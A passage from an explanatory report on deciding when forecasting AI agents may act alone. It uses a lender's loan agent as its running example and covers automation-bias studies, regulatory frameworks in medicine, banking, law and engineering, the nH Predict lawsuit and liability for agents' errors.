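An agent that shouldn't rely on its own reasoning can sometimes use a historical frequency or a market price instead of handing over to a person. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compared forecasting methods on 16 sets of ForecastBench questions from March to December 2025. One method used only history and, when a series had at least 20 comparable past periods, forecast mainly from how often the series had risen. Another combined evidence from several planned searches of stored documents. A third imitated a panel of five agents with a supervisor. A router chose among the methods using features such as the amount of history and whether a market price existed.

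| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Router, updated after each resolved set | 0.1839 |
| History | 0.1841 |
| Search | 0.1848 |
| Router with fixed rules | 0.1867 |
| Imitated panel | 0.2054 |

The best method depended on the source of the question. In the October set, forecasts based on history scored better than the panel's on 200 questions about armed conflict (0.111 against 0.154, where lower is better). The panel, which relied on market prices, did better on 70 questions from Polymarket (0.017 against 0.021). Choosing the method that had done best for each source in 2024 worked poorly in 2025.

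The updated router's lead over history alone is only 0.0002, which could easily be chance. The tests are also weaker evidence about reasoning than the title suggests, because they used fixed formulas in place of language models. They do support having the lender's agent start from the default rate of comparable past loans, where there are many, and depart from it only for evidence that has improved forecasts before.

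### Do people catch the errors?

The cost rule uses the officer's error rate on the cases handed over, and that rate may change once the officer sees the agent's answer. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when their own evidence contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

The usual benchmark is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The losses were mostly in decision tasks. Combinations did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved modern language models.

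Doctors in a 2024 trial also often failed to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, even though GPT-4 on its own scored much higher than either group.

People can also follow a model's bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in which the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on three of six cases. Doctors given the flawed advice scored about 73%, against 85% for those given correct advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training alone is not enough to prevent this.

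Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. In the 2023 experiment *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

If loan officers made mistakes at the same rates as those very experienced radiologists, they would misjudge about 32% of B's flagged loans: 54.5% of the 40% that B gets wrong, and 17.7% of the 60% it gets right. A review would then save about $660 per flagged loan instead of $3,600. On the safer loans, the officers would raise the error rate from 2.5% to almost 19%, mostly by overruling B's correct answers. Error rates from mammograms may not carry over to loans, but the example shows why a lender shouldn't assume that review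 can only help.

### Designs that reduce automation bias

One remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. A lender could show its officers the documents the agent collected and reveal its forecast only after they have recorded their own.

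Another option is to let the person decide and have the AI check their work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a 2025 study by Korom and colleagues, followed almost 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. The software reviewed clinicians' notes in the background and interrupted only for serious concerns. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the software used, took part in the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

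The most convincing trial, the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, used an AI system's risk scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. It included more than 100,000 women. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, whereas two radiologists read every image in the control group. This reduced the number of readings by 44%. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cancers discovered between screenings were no more common with the AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). This design is close to the cost rule, except that a person still read every image.

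Reviewers may also lose skill over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop. Still, a lender that measured its officers' error rate before it adopted the agent should measure it again.

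The lender can measure how often its officers catch mistakes without waiting for loans to mature, at least for clerical errors. If it slips 100 files with known mistakes into the officers' normal work and they catch 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. An officer who approves everything would be right on 97.5% of the safer loans but would catch none of the planted mistakes.

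## How do regulated professions decide what an agent may do?

A lender can use its own costs to work out which loans an agent should decide. In regulated work, a government agency or professional body also helps decide what an agent may do, partly because errors often harm people who had no part in choosing the agent. The rules in medicine, banking and law sort tasks mainly by how much harm an error would do and who checks the result. They rarely set a maximum error rate, though engineers who build safety equipment do work to such limits.

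### Medicine: the FDA's seven steps

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. As Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* explains, the aim is to establish whether a model's output is credible for one specific use. Drug discovery is outside its scope because, as pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* notes, it comes well before any decision by the FDA. A company works through seven steps:

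1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and how the company will use its output.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

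The risk in step 3 depends on model influence and decision consequence. C&M Health Law's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025) defines model influence as how much the model's evidence contributes compared with other evidence, and decision consequence as how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be.

In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which trial participants are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction to a drug. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the company now wants to let low-risk participants go home. The model's influence is high because its prediction alone determines who goes home, and the consequence of an error is high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction without treatment. In the other example, which Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) also describes, a model checks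 whether every vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. This model has less influence because the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before releasing the batch.

If the model is not good enough, the company can test it more rigorously, change how it is used, or add other evidence so that the company relies less on the model. For the lender, a loan officer's review would count as other evidence only if the officer has information the agent lacked.

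The FDA's draft guidance sets no maximum error rate, and FDA guidance doesn't bind companies. Companies still have to convince the agency that their evidence is sound.

### When medical advice becomes a device

Different rules apply to software that advises on individual patients. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

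- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that fails a condition may need the FDA's permission before its maker can sell it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly and treated software that gives a risk score for a specific disease as a device. In January 2026, the agency said it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

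The fourth condition is the hardest for a forecasting agent to meet. A doctor can check a laboratory result that the agent quotes, but usually can't find out why the agent put the risk at 40% rather than 30%.

### Banking: the old guidance and its replacement

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a faulty or misused model. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026.

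Under the new guidance, a bank judges how material a model is by its purpose and how much business depends on it. More material models get more rigorous checks. Validation normally comes before first use and covers the model's design and assumptions. It also includes outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. Independent experts with enough standing to force changes should challenge the model. A bank should validate a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

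The agencies refer to performance thresholds that the bank has set for itself, and they impose no error limit of their own. They say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance, though it may for breaking the law or for unsafe practices.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the exclusion and announces a plan to ask banks for information about their use of such systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, criticizes the exclusion for leaving bankers to work out how to handle agents themselves. For more than six months, US banks had detailed guidance for the statistical models they had used for decades but nothing comparable for generative and agentic AI, which they understood least.

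CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that bank examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in lending and say whether they had "kill switches". By October, examiners were asking how banks limit agents, who approves the agents' actions and whether anyone can trace their decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

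### The OCC's framework for agents

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners on what it calls "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the factors that examiners may consider, including how serious and how reversible a decision is, how much the system can do on its own, how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can trace its outputs. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments might be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

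The OCC's framework has four illustrative tiers, and Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the lowest and highest. In Tier 4, the lowest, people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data. In Tier 1, the highest, the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier.

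National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* describes human oversight in which a person either approves each action before it happens or monitors the system and can step in. In both cases, the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and time to refuse. The OCC warns that review can become ineffective when reviewers approve large numbers of cases, which fits the evidence on automation bias.

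Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) highlights the OCC's advice on stating a system's purpose. A bank may set testable limits that separate what the agent can do alone from what requires approval, abstention or escalation. The bank may treat any action outside those limits as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable.

The framework creates no new requirements, but banks will probably pay attention to it because the people who inspect them will use it.

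### The loan agent under the banking rules

Suppose the lender is a national bank and its system has three parts: a statistical scorecard that estimates the risk of default, an agent that gathers documents and adjusts the estimate, and a rule that blocks any loan above $10,000. The April guidance covers the scorecard but not the agent. It also excludes the $10,000 rule, because a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it doesn't count as a model. The November framework is aimed at the agent, so a single loan decision involves two sets of guidance.

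Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports some of the OCC's examples for the tiers. "Real-time credit decisioning" is in Tier 1, while AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers are in Tier 2. The lender's tier would therefore depend on the job it gives the agent:

| The agent's job | Likely tier |
|---|---|
| Approves or refuses loans on the spot | 1 (critical) |
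| Estimates the risk for an officer, who decides | 2 (high) |
| Writes to borrowers on its own initiative | 2 (high) |
| Summarises public news for staff, with no customer data | 4 (lowest) |

If the lender wants the agent to decide the 80 safer loans alone, it is in Tier 1. It could follow the framework like this:

1. Write a purpose that someone can test, such as "approve loans of up to $10,000 to existing customers with a forecast risk below 5%, and pass all others to an officer".
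2. List the agent in an inventory with its owner, supplier and permissions.
3. Assess the harm. The lender can't easily recover money it has paid out, while a borrower it wrongly refuses may be able to apply elsewhere.
4. Cap the number of loans the agent can approve in an hour, and install a switch that stops it.
5. Have independent staff test the agent, including with misleading documents.
6. Require the supplier to announce changes to the model, and retest after each one.
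7. Plan how to find and compensate every affected borrower if the agent goes wrong.

These steps don't establish whether an error rate of 2.5% on the safer loans is low enough, so the lender has to choose the risk target itself. Its outcomes analysis will be two years behind its lending.

For an agent that decides loan applications, the binding rules apply mainly to refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. "Income too low for the amount requested" counts as a specific reason, but a forecast of 40% doesn't. If the agent's reasons vary from run to run, the lender will have trouble showing which reasons were real. Regulation B also covers lenders that aren't banks, and it has no exemption for agents.

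### Law: checking and personal judgment

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and supervision, to their use of generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can do and where it fails. They must also check its output, and how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

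In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, they don't necessarily have to read all the rest. This argument is statistical, but the opinion gives no sample size. By the zero-failure bound, 59 accurate summaries would support the claim that fewer than 5% of the tool's summaries are wrong, provided the other contracts are of the same kind.

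California's state bar has issued new guidance that requires the responsible lawyer to have personally read and verified every citation in a court filing, according to Mondaq's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance On AI Use*. The article cites a Stanford University study in which legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Requiring lawyers to check every citation rather than a sample makes sense, because each check takes minutes and one invented case can bring sanctions.

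Other state bars have begun to address agents. According to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), Alabama's bar considers that lawyers breach their duty of competence if they deploy a tool without basic research into how it works and what it gets wrong. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include one guideline on bias, reliability and consequential uses and another on verification.

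*Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports on a draft opinion from Florida's bar under which agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The ABA had already said that lawyers may not leave such work to AI alone. A flat ban is easy to understand, and no one has to estimate a probability to apply it. But it treats a dispute over a $200 invoice the same as one over a merger, while the OCC's approach would put the two in different tiers.

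Under either approach, a lawyer could use an agent's estimate that a lawsuit has a 60% chance of success as one piece of evidence, but would have to use their own judgment in advising the client to settle or go to trial.

JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding. Lawyers must follow state conduct rules, and courts can punish false filings whether a person or an AI wrote them.

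### Engineering: failure rates tied to harm

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, does set numerical limits, using four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, each level is a range for the average probability that it fails when needed. The last column shows how many tests without a failure would demonstrate, at 95% confidence, that this probability is below the level's upper limit.

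| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

Engineers choose the level based on how often the harm would be acceptable. Suppose the water tank stands above a workshop, and its ordinary controls would let it overflow once in ten years. Because an overflow could injure someone, the owner accepts at most one overflow in 2,000 years. A separate shut-off system may fail at most 10/2,000 = 0.5% of the times it is needed, so it has to meet SIL 2.

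How often someone tests the equipment affects the result directly. If a valve jams at a rate of λ per year, and nobody notices until the next test, the average chance of finding it jammed is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where $T$ is the time between tests. For a valve that jams once in 100 years, the chance is 0.5% with yearly tests, 0.04% with monthly tests and 2.5% with a test every five years. The same valve could therefore count as SIL 2, SIL 3 or SIL 1.

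For software, the standard lists development methods that become stricter at higher levels. It doesn't rely on a failure rate, because software doesn't wear out at random like a valve. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. An engineer who wants an AI agent in the system can keep it out of the safety function, as in the tank example.

IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. The lender couldn't adopt its scale unchanged for default forecasts, because the arithmetic above assumes that failures are random and independent, but many loans default together in a recession.

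### Rules that cover every sector

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 legally requires the provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metric in the instructions. The Act gives no figure. The choice of metric matters because a provider could truthfully report 90% accuracy for an agent that predicts repayment for all 100 of the lender's loans and so misses all 10 defaults. A regulator might well reject the 90% figure as inappropriate for the purpose.

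Providers were due to comply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed this, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new deadline is 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations set their own risk tolerance. In 2026 NIST began an initiative on standards for agents, which deals mostly with security, identity and how agents connect to other systems. Those standards may help the lender prove which agent approved a loan, but they won't help it judge the quality of the forecast.

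### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The last column applies them to the lender.

| Level | User's role | What the loan officer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs each search |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work on the file with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions |
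| 4 | Approver | Approves the decisions that the agent refers |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent |

In this scheme, autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, so a lender can keep a very capable agent at level 2. The scheme provides a good vocabulary for describing a system, but no rule for choosing which level suits which task.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, comes closer to a rule for choosing tasks. If no one can verify a task's result, whoever delegates it should split it into smaller tasks until the results can be verified. This works for the documents and calculations in a loan report, but not for the forecast.

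### Comparing the frameworks

Of all these rules, only IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on failure:

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Error limit |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug framework | Draft guidance from 2025, not binding | None |
| Cures Act device conditions | Binding | None |
| US model risk guidance | Not binding, excludes agents | The bank's own |
| OCC framework | Not binding, written for examiners | None |
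| Regulation B | Binding | None |
| ABA Opinion 512 | Persuasive; state conduct rules bind | None |
| IEC 61508 | Binding where a law, regulator or contract requires it | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 | The provider states its own figure |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | The organisation's own |

The next table compares five of the frameworks on what they consider before anyone relies on a system.

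| | FDA drug framework | OCC framework | ABA Opinion 512 | IEC 61508 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consequence** | One of two risk factors | Main basis for the tier | Affects how much to check | Determines the failure limit | Puts listed uses in the high-risk class |
| **Reversibility** | No separate factor | A factor in the tier | No separate factor | Chance of escaping harm can count | Overseers must be able to reverse outputs |
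| **Speed of feedback** | Monitoring over the model's life | Ongoing monitoring | Lawyer checks before use | Test interval enters the calculation | Monitoring after sale |
| **Evidence for this use** | Tests for the context of use | Tests for the use case | Lawyer's own trial of the tool | Failure data and design methods | Tests against stated metrics |
| **Who can overrule** | The company, then the FDA | A reviewer with real authority | The lawyer | Often an automatic shut-off | A trained overseer |

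The frameworks agree most on considering the consequences of an error and requiring evidence on the specific use. The FDA or the OCC would give little weight to a good score on a public forecasting benchmark if no one had tested the agent on its intended use, such as a lender's own loans.

Professions other than engineering give too little weight to how quickly an agent's errors are discovered. If a lender's agent misstates a fee, a customer may complain within days, but if it underestimates defaults, the lender may make more than 2,000 further loans before finding out. The lender could account for this by giving the agent less autonomy on long loans than on short ones, even when the forecast risk is the same.

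### The dispute over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is defending a lawsuit that families of patients filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lawsuit is about nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgment and cut off payment for care that patients still needed. They also allege that the algorithm has an error rate of more than 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that physicians decide coverage according to Medicare's criteria.

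The 90% is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, so it isn't an error rate for all refusals. The families say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But many patients who were wrongly refused may have been too ill to appeal.

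In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The insurer's own documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could consider whether that was true without judging the medical decisions. The ruling only settled which claims could proceed, and did not find that the algorithm was inaccurate or that it had replaced the doctors.

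Two other pieces of evidence are relevant to the case but don't settle it. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length predicted by the algorithm, nH Predict. If that is right, the staff had little real power to overrule it. A US Senate subcommittee found in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but this doesn't show how many of the refusals nH Predict caused.

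Like a default forecast that raises the borrower's interest rate, a length-of-stay forecast can cause the outcome it predicts, because many patients will leave on the day the insurer stops paying. In February 2024, Medicare's administrators told insurers that an algorithm may help to predict the length of a stay, but that the prediction alone can't justify ending care.

### Who pays for an agent's errors

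The organisation that uses an agent is usually responsible for the agent's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy didn't allow that, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the customer 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

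The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement about an existing policy, which the airline could have checked at the time. A customer who sued over an honest forecast that turned out wrong would have a harder case, because an event given a 10% chance can happen without anyone having been careless. To show carelessness, the customer would need evidence about how the company tested and used the agent.

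By default, the lender can't pass much of this responsibility to its supplier. OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms warn that output may be inaccurate, and forbid customers to use output about a person for decisions on matters such as credit, insurance or medical care. They also limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Business customers sign different agreements and can negotiate.

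The OCC holds a bank accountable for an agent even if an outside company built and runs it. Greenberg Traurig notes that the bank is also accountable for AI from a supplier's own supplier, with whom it has no contract. Mayer Brown recommends writing into the contract what the agent may do and exactly when it must stop and ask a person. Such terms give the bank a claim if the agent approves a loan outside its limits, but the bank still bears the loss if a loan within those limits isn't repaid.

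Insurance can cover some of the remaining risk. Munich Re, Armilla and others sell policies that pay when a model misses an agreed accuracy level, but ordinary business policies may not cover such failures. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, found that standard policies leave large gaps and that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The increase is so large partly because there can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021.

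Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a year, each of $5,000, to its safest borrowers, of whom 0.2% default in an ordinary year and 10% in a recession. It buys a policy that covers defaults above 1% of loans. In an ordinary year, the insurer almost certainly pays nothing. In a recession, it pays for 90 of the 100 defaults, or $450,000 if the lender recovers none of the money. With one recession every ten years, the insurer has to charge about $45,000 a year, or $45 per loan, before its own costs. The lender pays this small regular amount to avoid a rare large loss. The policy doesn't compensate creditworthy borrowers whom the agent wrongly refuses.
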